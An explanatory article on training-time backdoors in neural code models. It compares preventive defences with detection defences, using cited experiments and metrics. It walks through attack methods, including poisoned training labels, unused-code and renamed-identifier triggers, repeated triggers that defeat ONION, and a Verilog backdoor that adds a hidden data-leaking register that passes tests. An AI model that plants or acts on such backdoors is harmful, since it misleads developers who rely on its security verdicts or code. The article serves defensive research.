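# Preventing versus detecting training-time backdoors in code models

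## What is a training-time backdoor, and what must each kind of defence achieve?

A training-time backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns from tampered training data. If an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model returns an output that an attacker chose. On all other inputs it works normally. Researchers first showed the attack on image classifiers and later applied it to code models. These are neural networks that take or produce source code, for example to find defects, match duplicate functions or repair bugs. Code models are an obvious target because much of their training data comes from public repositories and forums to which strangers can contribute.

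Defences fall into two kinds. Preventive defences return an answer for every input and aim to stop the trigger from affecting that answer. Detection defences flag a training example, an input or a whole model as suspect, and leave the next step to whoever runs the system. Detection is commonly seen as more tractable for code models. Whether it is depends partly on what each kind of defence is required to achieve, and those requirements are quite different.

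### A vulnerable function that passes as safe

Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, give the example of a 14-line C function from QEMU, an open-source machine emulator. The function opens a file object for remote direct memory access, which lets one computer read or write another's memory directly. Near its start, the function requests a block of memory, but it never checks whether the request succeeded. The function is labelled "vulnerable" in the dataset they used, and Hussain and colleagues point to the missing check as the likely weakness.

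They had trained CodeBERT, a model of about 125 million parameters that starts out with general training on code and natural language, to sort functions into vulnerable and safe. Part of the training data was poisoned. The resulting model correctly labels the original QEMU function vulnerable. Then they added one line, `int capacity = 5333;`. The line declares a variable that nothing else uses, and it stands directly after a `return` statement, so it never even runs. The program behaves exactly as before, flaw included, but the model now labels it safe. (Deleting that one line brings the correct label back, a fact that some detectors exploit.)

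A developer might use the poisoned model in an editor to check a snippet that came from the attacker, see the verdict "safe" and merge the code.

### How poisoned examples create the rule

Most of this literature assumes that the attacker contributes some training data and controls nothing else. To poison an ordinary example, the attacker inserts the trigger into the input and replaces the correct output with the target output. For the QEMU model, the attacker poisoned a few per cent of the training set by adding an unused line to functions labelled "vulnerable" and changing the label to "safe". The developer, unaware of this, trains on all the data as usual.

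Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, write the effect as a single optimisation problem:

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x^p,y^p)\in D_{\text{poison}}}\big[L(f(x^p;\theta),y^p)\big]$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves further from the recorded answer $y$. The clean term trains the model to perform its intended task on normal inputs. The poisoned term trains it to give the attacker's answer $y^p$ on any input $x^p$ that contains the trigger. Training adjusts the parameters to make the sum of the two terms small, and $\theta_p$ is the result.

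In practice, the training program averages the loss over the mixed dataset instead of computing the two terms separately, so the poisoned term counts only in proportion to its share of the data. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang et al., 2020), a survey mostly about image models, gives the term's weight for the basic form of the attack as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, which is 1/99 at a poisoning rate of 1%.

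Such a small weight can be enough because the two terms hardly conflict. An unused variable called `capacity` with the value 5333 occurs in practically no clean code, so the model can attach any output to it without performing worse on other inputs. The trigger is also easy to learn because it predicts the recorded label on every poisoned example, whereas the real signs of a memory error in C are varied and subtle.

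For the same reason, good clean accuracy does not show whether a model has a backdoor. Developers normally test a new model on held-out examples without triggers. This measures only the clean term, which the attack barely changes. Yang and colleagues trained CodeBERT to repair Java bugs. Without poisoning, it scored 72.20 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of tokens the output shares with a reference answer. With 1% of the training examples poisoned by unused code, it scored 72.28, and the trigger produced the attacker's code on 96.72% of test inputs. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for defect detection, where the average accuracy of the poisoned models stayed within 0.6 points of the clean model's 63.10%.

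Clean scores sometimes fall when the dataset is small. Lyra, one of the datasets Yang and colleagues used, has only 1,600 training examples, and in one poisoned run CodeBERT's BLEU score fell from 60.64 to 45.42. But the attack barely worked in that run, with only 1.21% of triggered inputs producing the attacker's output. On the same data, another model, CodeT5, lost about half a point of BLEU while its backdoor worked 97% of the time. A drop in the clean score is therefore a poor warning sign, and a developer who has only the poisoned model has no clean version to compare it with.

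### What a trigger looks like in code

A trigger for an image model can be a small patch of pixels. Triggers in code are more constrained. Lee and colleagues note that a poisoned program has to compile and behave as it did before, or compilers, tests and reviewers will catch it. Most of the experiments use one of three types of trigger.

- Unused code is a statement or branch that never affects the result, like the added line in the QEMU function.
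- Renamed identifiers carry the trigger in the name of a variable or function, which makes no difference to what the program does.
- Equivalent rewrites, the subject of Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, exchange a common way of writing something for a rarer way of writing the same thing, such as a `while` loop for a `for` loop.

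Within each type, the attacker may use one fixed pattern or vary it from example to example, so a list of known bad strings offers limited protection.

### The tasks, and the scores to beat

Three tasks recur throughout the research, each with a standard dataset. The split sizes, trivial scores and model scores in this table are from *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested several defences on all three tasks.

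| Task | Dataset | Attacker's target output | Test examples | Score of a trivial answer | Score of undefended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection: is this function vulnerable? | Devign, C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU | "safe" | 2,732 | 54% accuracy (always "safe") | about 62% accuracy |
| Clone detection: do these two functions do the same thing? | BigCloneBench, pairs of Java functions | "not a clone" | 10,000 | 87% accuracy (always "not a clone") | about 97% accuracy |
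| Program repair: write the corrected function | Bugs2Fix, Java functions with known fixes | code with an infinite loop | 5,835 | no simple equivalent | about 83 BLEU |

In the Devign test split, 1,255 of the 2,732 functions are defective, so a program that always answers "safe" is right 54% of the time. CodeBERT scores about 62% and CodeT5 a little under 61%, so what these models have learned about vulnerabilities adds only some six to eight points. A defence that lowers accuracy by four points removes half or more of that gain. The labels are also imperfect. Devign found candidates by searching commit messages for security fixes, which Hussain and colleagues acknowledge may not capture every kind of vulnerability.

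Clone detection leaves more room in absolute terms, but 97% is a weaker result than it appears because only 1,329 of the 10,000 test pairs are clones.

BLEU scores for code repair are hard to interpret. Mu and colleagues report about 83 for CodeBERT and Yang and colleagues report about 72, on splits of identical size, so scores from different papers are not comparable and only the change within a paper means much. A bug fix also usually alters only a few tokens, so output that merely repeats the buggy function overlaps heavily with the correct one and can score highly. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, instead counted exact matches with the reference fix, which their undefended CodeBERT produced 15.2% of the time.

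### Measuring a defence

Prevention has two requirements. According to Mu and colleagues, a defence that acts on inputs must neutralise the trigger, and it must preserve the meaning of harmless code in both clean and poisoned inputs. Two metrics measure how well a defence meets these requirements.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For generated code, researchers use BLEU or a similar score instead. They measure it with and without the defence to see how much the defence reduces it.

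The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target output. In defect detection, the triggered inputs are normally vulnerable functions, since the attacker gains nothing by having a safe function labelled safe. An effective defence lowers the ASR, but how low it can reasonably go varies by task. Lee and colleagues trained a CodeBERT model on unpoisoned data, and through ordinary error it still labelled 51% to 63% of triggered vulnerable functions safe, depending on the trigger. The corresponding figure was about 8% for clone detection and essentially zero for repair, because an unpoisoned model does not produce the attacker's patch by chance.

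An ASR of 55% after a defence can therefore mean that the backdoor is completely gone, if the task is defect detection, or that half the attack still works, if the task is clone detection. Removing the trigger should return the model to its usual error rate, so an ASR far below 50% on Devign probably has another cause, such as a general bias towards answering "vulnerable".

Papers also define ASR differently. Chen and colleagues count a success only when the model gave a different answer before the trigger was added, which excludes most ordinary errors and so lowers the ASR. For repair, Yang and colleagues accept any output that contains the malicious code, while Lee and colleagues require the whole output to match the attacker's patch.

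Detection requires a different pair of measures. Recall is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags. A detector can achieve perfect recall by flagging everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing, so neither number is informative without the other.

Many papers instead report precision (the share of flagged items that really are poisoned) or the F1 score, which combines precision with recall. Both depend on the share of test items that are poisoned. Hussain and colleagues used test sets split about evenly between poisoned and clean inputs. Suppose a detector catches every poisoned input and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. On an even split, its precision is 91%. If one input in a thousand is poisoned, its precision is about 1%, and a reviewer would check roughly a hundred clean inputs for each poisoned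 one. The false-alarm rate is 10% in both cases, so it is a safer guide than precision to how a detector tested in the laboratory will perform in actual use.

### Where a defence can act

Chen and colleagues sort defences for code models by whether they act before, during or after training. After training, a defender can work on either the model itself or its inputs, so there are four places to intervene.

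| Place | What the defender must control | What the defence does |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The dataset, and the means to train on what remains | Flags suspect examples and deletes them |
| Training process | The loss function or training schedule | Hinders the model from linking trigger and target output |
| Trained model | The model's parameters, usually with some clean examples | Flags the model as suspect, or alters it to break the link |
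| Each input | The path by which inputs reach the model | Flags the input, or rewrites all or part of it |

Which rows a defender can use depends on where the model came from, and Li and colleagues distinguish three situations. Someone who trains on a third party's dataset can use every row. Someone who hands the training to an outside platform can no longer vouch for the data or the training process, but can still examine and alter the finished model. Someone who adopts a finished model can do the same if its files are available, but can work only with the inputs if the model is reached through an online service. Much everyday use is now through such services. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) notes that outsiders usually cannot reach the training data of large hosted models, so recent attack research has moved towards the customisation stage and the moment of use. Most of the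 evidence on training-time backdoors comes from much smaller models that researchers can train themselves.

Defences that examine the trained model face a further complication, because finding a pattern that works like a trigger does not by itself prove that anyone poisoned the model. Chen and colleagues found patterns in unpoisoned models that push many inputs towards one output. In UniXcoder, another small code model, such patterns turned 62% of functions from "safe" to "vulnerable" and 74% the other way. These natural backdoors come from chance correlations in clean data.

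### Two meanings of "prevention"

Researchers use the word "prevention" differently. Lee and colleagues reserve it for methods that stop a backdoor from forming during training. Li and colleagues use it for preventing either the creation of a backdoor or its activation, which includes defences that alter or screen inputs. Chen and colleagues apply it to filtering the training data, changing the training process and screening inputs. A claim that prevention is hard or easy may therefore refer to different kinds of defence.

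Sorting defences by what they deliver avoids most of the confusion between prevention and detection. Modifying the loss function is prevention, since the resulting model gives an output for every input. A program that warns "this function may contain a trigger" is detection. Some methods combine the two. *CodePurify* first checks whether an input looks poisoned and, if it does, replaces the suspected trigger and runs the model again.

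Training-data filtering is the defence easiest to misclassify, because it detects poisoned examples in order to prevent a backdoor. A model that is never trained on those examples doesn't learn the backdoor. Li and colleagues judge detectors of suspect models and inputs by precision, recall and F1, but they judge data filters by the ASR and clean accuracy of the resulting model. They do this because losing some clean examples can be worthwhile if the filter removes more of the poisoned ones. Discarding a tenth of the clean training set may barely harm the model, whereas an input detector with the same false-alarm rate interrupts one in ten legitimate requests.

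## Why is it harder to correct a poisoned prediction than to flag it?

A detector only has to classify the altered QEMU function as suspicious or not, and "suspicious" is correct however the detector reached it. It does not have to find the line `int capacity = 5333;` or determine whether the function is vulnerable.

Correcting a poisoned prediction is harder than flagging it because a preventive defence has to produce the right prediction for the function itself. It must break the trigger, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like. It must leave the rest of the function intact, especially the unchecked memory request, which is the evidence for the correct prediction. The model must then classify the function correctly from that evidence. The defence must also preserve the predictions for ordinary inputs, which were already good.

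Mu and colleagues call it "very challenging" to locate triggers accurately enough to meet these demands. After finding a trigger, the defender still has to remove it. An unused statement can simply be deleted, but deleting a variable's name leaves code that no longer parses, so the defender has to replace the name with a harmless one.

The model's own ability also limits what prevention can achieve. Lee and colleagues' unpoisoned CodeBERT classified more than half of triggered vulnerable functions as safe, so even if a defence removed every trigger, the model would still classify fewer than half of those functions correctly. A detector could in principle flag all of them.

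This comparison makes detection look somewhat better than it is, because a flag warns the developer without providing the verdict they wanted. Somebody still has to decide what to do next, and a fair comparison has to include that work.

### The accounting

Suppose a system checks each input with a detector and rewrites only the inputs that the detector flags. Six quantities describe it:

- $r$ is the detector's recall and $f$ is its false-alarm rate.
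- $A$ is the model's clean accuracy on unaltered inputs, and $A_T$ is its accuracy on clean inputs after rewriting.
- $S$ is the attack success rate on unaltered triggered inputs, and $S_T$ is the rate after rewriting.

A share $f$ of clean inputs goes through the rewriter and the rest do not. A share $r$ of triggered inputs goes through it and the rest do not. So the whole system has

$$\text{clean accuracy} = (1-f)A + fA_T, \qquad \text{ASR} = (1-r)S + rS_T.$$

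Rewriting every input is the special case $r = f = 1$, which gives $A_T$ and $S_T$.

In a hypothetical example, a model has clean accuracy $A = 0.90$ and a backdoor that always works, so attack success is $S = 1$. Rewriting lowers clean accuracy to $A_T = 0.80$ and attack success to $S_T = 0.30$. The detector catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

| Policy | Clean accuracy | ASR |
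|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rewrite every input | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Rewrite flagged inputs | 0.895 | 0.335 |
| Refuse flagged inputs | 0.90 on the 95% of clean inputs that get an answer | 0.05 |

Rearranging the formulas shows why the third row looks so much better than the second. Selective rewriting lowers clean accuracy by $f(A - A_T)$ and the ASR by $r(S - S_T)$. It therefore achieves 95% of the ASR reduction from rewriting everything, with 5% of the loss in clean accuracy.

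The last two rows differ in ASR because selective rewriting answers flagged inputs, while the other policy refuses them. Both policies use the same detector and miss the same 5% of triggered inputs. The other 28.5 points of selective rewriting's ASR come from inputs that the detector caught but the rewriter failed to correct. A perfect detector would only lower that ASR from 33.5% to 30%, so correction is the bottleneck in this example. However, if a missing answer counts as a failure, the refusing system handles only 85.5% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 89.5% for selective rewriting.

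The balance also depends on how common triggers are. Suppose that 100 inputs in 100,000 contain one. Rewriting every input stops about 70 attacks and adds roughly 10,000 wrong answers on clean inputs. Rewriting only flagged inputs stops about 67 attacks and adds 500 wrong answers. Refusing flagged inputs stops 95 attacks but leaves about 5,000 clean inputs unanswered. These counts alone don't determine the best policy, because one successful attack may do far more damage than one ordinary mistake. But rewriting every input is hard to justify if a decent detector is available.

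Mu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with CodePurify, which normally rewrites only the inputs it classifies as poisoned. They compared it with a version that rewrites every input. Rewriting every input reduced the attack success rate slightly further, but in program repair the average BLEU score was 25% lower with CodeBERT and 32% lower with CodeT5. The normal version reduced BLEU by only about 0.15 points. If the clean-accuracy formula roughly holds for BLEU, the detection step flagged well under 1% of clean inputs.

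The clean-accuracy estimate assumes that the clean inputs a detector flags are typical, so that the model is as accurate on them as on any others and rewriting harms them to the usual degree. This may well be wrong for CodePurify, which flags an input when masking one name or statement changes the model's confidence much more than masking any other. The model's prediction for a clean function flagged this way depends heavily on a single element, which CodePurify then replaces, so the harm per false alarm could be well above average. In the worst case, the model would be right about every flagged clean input before the rewriting and wrong afterwards, and clean accuracy in the example would be 0.85 instead of 0.895. The ASR formula similarly assumes that the triggers a detector catches are typical, but they may be unusually easy or unusually hard to break.

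### What a low attack success rate can hide

The accounting takes ASR at face value, and ASR can mislead in both directions.

It can make a successful defence look like a partial failure, because the model's ordinary mistakes put a floor under it. That floor can be subtracted. Let $m$ be the share of triggered inputs to which an unpoisoned model gives the target output. The share of the backdoor's effect that survives a defence is then

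$$\frac{S_T - m}{S - m}.$$

With $m = 0.20$ in the worked example, an $S_T$ of 0.30 means that about an eighth of the effect survives, not three tenths. The correction can reverse a ranking. With CodeBERT, CodePurify left an average ASR of 44% on defect detection and 18% on clone detection. The first looks far worse. Yet it is already below the floor that Lee and colleagues measured for defect detection, while the 18% is some ten points above their floor of about 8% for clone detection. (The comparison is rough, since the two teams trained their own models and used different triggers.)

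An ASR far below the floor raises the opposite suspicion, that the defence is overriding predictions without analysing the code. A crude defence could answer "vulnerable" whenever its detector fires. If the detector catches 95% of triggers, the ASR drops to 5%, which looks like excellent prevention, but the defence would also label a safe function vulnerable if it contained the trigger. The usual test can't expose this because researchers add the trigger only to vulnerable functions, and with only two labels, flipping the attacker's answer on those functions always gives the right one.

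Something like this may explain the results in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Their method, EliBadCode, alters a trained model to break the link between trigger and target output. In one CodeBERT model, it lowered the ASR on defect detection from 100% to 0.24%. Clean accuracy afterwards was 62.57%, or about 1,020 errors on the 2,732 test functions. If the model missed only 0.24% of all vulnerable functions, nearly all those errors would be safe functions labelled vulnerable, and about 69% of safe functions would be mislabelled this way.

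A likelier explanation is that the repaired model still misses many ordinary vulnerable functions but now treats the trigger as a sign of vulnerability. Sun and colleagues' training objective for the repair pushes triggered inputs away from the target label, "safe", and the only other label is "vulnerable". Stopping the attack is a real gain, but it doesn't show that the model can classify triggered functions correctly. Adding the trigger to safe functions as well would show which explanation is right.

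With CodePurify, the average attack success rate against CodeT5 on defect detection was 4.3%. In the same experiments, Mu and colleagues filtered the training data and retrained CodeT5 on what remained, and the attack success rate against those retrained models never fell below 52%.

Generated code has no opposite label to flip to, so avoiding the attacker's target output doesn't guarantee good code. A model that returned an empty answer would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the output contains the malicious code, and they measure BLEU only on clean inputs, so neither metric shows whether a defended model correctly repairs a buggy function that contains the trigger. They also tested moderate-fitting, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. It reduced the ASR of a CodeBERT model on the Lyra dataset from 18% to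 zero, but BLEU fell from 56 to 34, which means the model became much worse at its intended task.

Correctness tests are not enough by themselves either. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The paper judges a design by simulating it and checking its outputs. The attacker's target output is a normal design with two extra lines, which create a hidden register that copies the module's input and could leak it. The register doesn't affect the circuit's logic, so the compromised design passes every check. An evaluation of prevention for generated code must therefore test separately, on triggered inputs, whether the malicious part is gone and whether the code does what the user requested.

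### Which route researchers consider more practical

Ye and colleagues, who introduced triggers based on equivalent rewrites, make the clearest case for detection. They divide defences into those that change the model or its training and those that find and remove poisoned examples beforehand. They argue that changing the model often requires a lot of computation and may harm performance on clean inputs, and they call filtering the data "a more practical solution for code models".

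This claim is narrower than "detection is easier than prevention" because it covers only filters for training data, not detectors that screen inputs while the model is in use. Ye and colleagues give it as a reason for their focus, but they ran no experiment comparing the two kinds of defence. Their own results count somewhat against it, since the detectors they tested missed most of the poisoned examples that used the new triggers. In their discussion, they call for both better screening of training data and ways to harden the model itself.

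Other researchers who work on attacks have reservations about general-purpose detectors. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) notes that methods that look for statistical anomalies often do poorly on code because of its syntax, and that detectors designed for code do better. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that anomalies are hard to define in code because programmers can write the same operation in many legitimate ways, and a pattern that looks odd in one place may be normal in another.

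Yang and colleagues argue more directly against detection. They write that most existing defences try to find and remove triggers from poisoned data, and in their experiments these methods were resource-intensive and not particularly effective for code models. They instead propose DeCE, a modified loss function.

Yang and colleagues' main evidence about filtering concerns BKI, a method that estimates how important each token in the training data is, removes the examples it classifies as poisoned and retrains the model. They tested it with CodeBERT on two small datasets for writing database code from a description, with a trigger word inserted three times. The attack success rate fell from 87% to 18% on Pisces but rose from 57% to 94% on Lyra. They attribute the rise to BKI wrongly removing clean examples, so that poisoned ones made up a larger share of what remained.

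That can happen, but only if the filter does worse than chance. If a share $p$ of the data is poisoned, the share after filtering is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)},$$

which exceeds $p$ only when $f$ is greater than $r$. The filter would have to delete clean examples at a higher rate than poisoned ones. Random variation is another possible explanation. Lyra has only 80 poisoned examples at the 5% poisoning rate used here, and the undefended attack was erratic on it, with an ASR of 16% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 5% at 2% and 57% at 5%. BKI also worked perfectly in at least one case. For a CodeGen model trained to repair Java bugs, with a function name as the trigger, it reduced the ASR from 98% to zero with no loss of BLEU. The results show that this filter is unreliable, which is a weaker conclusion than that detection is the wrong approach.

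The complaint about computing time has more support. Mu and colleagues timed two other training-data filters, including the retraining that follows. Filtering and retraining took an hour for defect detection, three hours for clone detection and 24 hours for program repair. Changing the loss function requires only the one training run that the developer would have done anyway. Screening inputs requires no retraining but makes each request slower. CodePurify, which both screens and rewrites inputs, took 0.21 seconds per function in defect detection, compared with 0.01 seconds for the model alone.

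Sun and colleagues object specifically to input detectors, which leave the backdoor in the model and cannot show whether a model has one when no triggered input is available. A month without alarms might mean that the model is clean or that the attacker has not used the trigger yet. This objection is strong for someone deciding whether to adopt a downloaded model, but weaker for someone who only needs to block attacks as they arrive. It does not apply to detection performed on the model itself, which is how EliBadCode begins, by searching for a trigger and deciding whether the model looks backdoored.

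Chen and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later studied the natural backdoors that arise in models trained on clean data. Filtering cannot help in this case because there are no poisoned examples to find. Unlearning, which is further training to break the link between a trigger and its output, mitigated the natural backdoors they had detected. The other defences they tried, including ones applied before and during training, did not do so consistently.

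In the Verilog study, Yang, Hu and colleagues, who include the lead author of the DeCE paper, write that the "detection-based paradigm struggles to keep pace" with more sophisticated attacks. Filters miss a trigger such as the word "security" in a request for a "security Verilog module" because it fits naturally. Checking the output is also difficult, since the hidden register passes automated tests and manual inspection is expensive. A mistake matters more than in ordinary software because nobody can patch a chip after manufacture.

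A preventive alternative acts while the model writes its answer. A small second model reduces the user's request to its functional requirements, for example "8-bit synchronous counter". The main model computes its probabilities for the next piece of code twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one. If the two sets of probabilities differ sharply, the system gives more weight to those from the reduced request. Across three attacks and three models of about seven billion parameters each, this lowered the average attack success rate from 89% to about 2%, with negligible reported harm to the quality of the designs.

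The result is good evidence that prevention need not have serious drawbacks, but the method assumes that the trigger is in wording that does not affect what the circuit does. The defender therefore knows roughly where to look without knowing the trigger. An attacker could get around this by hiding the trigger in a functional requirement, although Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that such triggers are harder to use. They also found that deleting all non-functional wording made the generated code worse, so their system departs from the full request mainly when the two sets of probabilities disagree.

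## Why do defences that rewrite every input also change clean predictions?

When the trigger is unknown, a defence that rewrites every input has to change a lot of each input to have a good chance of breaking the trigger. This also changes some of the evidence that the model needs for its ordinary prediction. Rewriting can also produce code unlike anything in the training data, and the model may then make a wrong prediction even though all the evidence is still there.

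A rewriter that can't identify the trigger may alter both the unused line in the QEMU function, which is the trigger, and the unchecked memory request, which is the evidence of the flaw. Suppose it replaces each element of a function with probability $q$, and the trigger and the evidence are one element each. Breaking the trigger 90% of the time requires $q = 0.9$, which also destroys the evidence 90% of the time.

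An attacker can force the defence to rewrite more of every input by inserting three copies of the trigger, any one of which is enough to activate the backdoor. If the rewriter changes each copy independently with probability $q$, it changes all three with probability $q^3$, so $q$ must be about 0.97 to remove them all about 90% of the time. Clean predictions are more likely to stay correct when the evidence for them appears in many places, because the model can lose some of it and still be right.

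Real defences are designed to do better than chance, either by estimating which parts of the input are suspicious or by rewording the input in a way that should keep its meaning. The harm to clean predictions depends on how accurate the estimate is and how well the rewording keeps that meaning.

### Why code is harder to rewrite than an image

Researchers first developed this kind of defence for images. Mu and colleagues describe the usual method, which adds random noise to a picture to disrupt any trigger and then uses a generative model to restore a clean version. Small restoration errors seldom matter, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog if its colours are slightly wrong.

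They give two reasons why the recipe doesn't carry over to code. Code has strict syntax and structure, so random changes easily destroy its meaning. Deleting a single bracket can stop a function from parsing. Code also consists of discrete tokens, so noise can't be made arbitrarily small. No token lies halfway between `<` and `<=`, and exchanging one for the other can create or remove a memory error.

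Restoring code can also remove the bugs that a model is meant to find. A generative model fills gaps with the code that usually comes next, and programmers usually check whether a memory allocation succeeded. If a QEMU function is vulnerable because it lacks that check, the generative model might add it.

Replacing `buffer_length` with `v3` makes no difference to a compiler, but it can also remove information that a model uses, because a model trained on human-written code can learn a lot about a function's purpose from its names. Still, replacing names appears to do less harm than replacing whole statements. When Mu and colleagues tested one version of CodePurify that replaces only names and another that replaces only statements, the names-only version kept higher clean scores. It was also much weaker against triggers made of unused code, so a defender who chooses it is assuming that the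 trigger is a name.

### How ONION chooses what to delete

ONION is a common baseline in experiments on code models. Qi and colleagues proposed it for ordinary text, on the theory that a trigger word usually doesn't fit its sentence and that deleting it makes the sentence more fluent. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict from the words before it:

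$$p_0 = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

As *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) sets out the method, ONION processes an input $w_1, \dots, w_n$ as follows.

1. A language model computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole input.
2. ONION deletes the word $w_i$, and the language model computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. This happens once for every word.
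3. Each word gets a suspicion score, $f_i = p_0 - p_i$. A high score means that the text became much more fluent without the word.
4. ONION deletes the words with the highest scores and passes the rest to the model that it protects.

The last step needs either a score threshold or a fixed number of deletions. A setting that deletes more words catches more triggers but also removes more legitimate text.

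ONION judges one word at a time, so no single deletion removes the line `int capacity = 5333;` from the QEMU function. Deleting `int` leaves `capacity = 5333;`, which looks like an ordinary assignment. Deleting either `capacity` or `5333` causes a syntax error, which may raise the perplexity and hide how odd the deleted token was. Whether a partial deletion disables the trigger depends on which part of the line the model learned.

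ONION can also delete words from the rest of the function. The function deals with remote direct memory access, a specialised subject, so some of its legitimate names may well be less predictable to a language model than `capacity`, which is a common English word and a common variable name. If ONION deletes the name of the function that requests the memory, it also removes the evidence of the flaw. The classifier could then answer "safe", and that answer would count as a successful attack. In defect detection, deleting legitimate names can therefore raise the measured ASR as well as lower clean accuracy.

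The choice of language model also matters. The original ONION used GPT-2, which was trained mostly on web text and may assign ordinary code a low probability. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced it with CodeGPT, which has the same design but was trained on source code. Mu and colleagues describe their ONION baseline as using GPT-2, so their results may understate how well a version adapted to code could perform.

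The same scores can also be used for detection. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), a study of text classifiers, treats a large change in perplexity as a sign that the whole input is poisoned. A legitimate but unusual word then causes a false alarm, but the input stays unchanged.

### ONION in the CodePurify comparison

Mu and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of ONION on code. They attacked CodeBERT and CodeT5 on defect detection, clone detection and program repair, using four attacks, each at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, for a total of 48 scenarios.

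Three of the four attacks insert unused code. One always inserts the same piece, one generates a different piece for each example from a set of grammar rules, and one comes from a toolkit called CodePoisoner. The fourth, also from CodePoisoner, renames an identifier. To measure ASR, Mu and colleagues added triggers to every vulnerable function in the defect-detection test set, every clone pair in the clone-detection set and 15% of the repair examples. They compared CodePurify with two other input defences, one of them ONION, and with two training-data filters.

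Each figure below is an average over the four attacks and two poisoning rates. The clean score is accuracy for the two detection tasks and BLEU for repair.

| Task | Model | Clean score, no defence | Clean score, ONION | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 62.52 | 58.03 | 99.92% | 74.45% |
| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 60.54 | 56.41 | 99.10% | 64.21% |
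| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 96.93 | 95.87 | 100% | 96.66% |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 97.31 | 96.07 | 100% | 95.55% |
| Program repair | CodeBERT | 83.29 | 47.76 | 99.53% | 47.62% |
| Program repair | CodeT5 | 83.59 | 57.43 | 98.97% | 59.70% |

On defect detection, ONION lowered CodeBERT's accuracy by 4.5 points. A program that always answers "safe" scores 54.1%, so ONION removed about half of CodeBERT's margin over that baseline. CodeT5 lost nearly two thirds of its smaller margin. ONION protected only partially against the backdoor. It left an ASR of 74%, compared with Lee and colleagues' floor of 51% to 63% for an unpoisoned CodeBERT, which means that roughly a third to a half of the backdoor's effect survived.

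On clone detection, ONION lowered accuracy by only about one point, but it left the ASR above 95%. Perhaps accuracy fell so little because two copies of the same function share so many features that deleting a few tokens rarely changes the prediction.

Program repair suffered most, probably because the model must reproduce nearly all of its input. If a function is missing a token, a classifier can still label it correctly, but a repair model that copies the function will leave the token out of its output too.

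A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that ONION deletes a share $d$ of the tokens at random and that the model copies what is left. A run of $n$ tokens in the output matches the reference only if no deletion fell inside it, which has probability $(1-d)^{n-1}$. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the matching shares for runs of one to four tokens and applies a penalty for short output, so the score shrinks by the factor

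$$(1-d)^{3/2}\, e^{-d/(1-d)}.$$

CodeBERT's BLEU fell to 0.57 of its original value, which corresponds to deleting about one token in five. The share actually deleted may be lower, because a model can also make new mistakes when it receives broken code. CodeT5's results suggest that this happened, since its final score was almost ten points higher even though both repair models presumably received the same edited functions, as ONION scores words with its own language model.

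The results also vary widely by trigger, which the averages don't show. With CodeBERT on program repair, the ASR after applying ONION was 24% to 53% for unused-code triggers but 74% for renamed identifiers. A variable name usually appears several times in a function, so deleting one occurrence leaves the others in place.

ONION is also slow because it has to evaluate the text again for every word that it might delete. In defect detection, it took 2.47 seconds per function, compared with 0.01 seconds for the model alone.

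### The same cost whether or not the trigger goes

GPT-2 should be better suited to English requests than to C functions, and Yang and colleagues tested ONION on such requests. They used Lyra, the small dataset in which a model writes database code from a description. The attacker put the meaningless word "bb" into the description once or three times, or used a particular sentence structure as the trigger. These are the results for CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters:

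| Trigger | BLEU, no defence | BLEU, ONION | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bb" once | 74.8 | 66.9 | 90.3% | 10.9% |
| "bb" three times | 75.0 | 60.5 | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Sentence structure | 74.9 | 64.2 | 90.3% | 90.3% |

ONION worked well against a single "bb" trigger, though it lowered BLEU by eight points. It did almost nothing against three copies, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its focus on single trigger words. Deleting one copy leaves the other two in the input. When the trigger was a sentence structure, ONION had no odd word to delete, and the attack success rate did not change.

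ONION has no way to identify clean requests in advance, so it searches every request for a trigger and deletes whatever looks most out of place. BLEU fell by eight to fourteen points in every case. This loss affects all ordinary use, including in the cases where the defence provides no protection.

### Training the model on rewritten code

If a rewrite leaves the code in an unfamiliar form but preserves the evidence the model needs for its prediction, retraining the model on code in that form should reduce the damage. Retraining can't recover evidence that the rewrite has destroyed.

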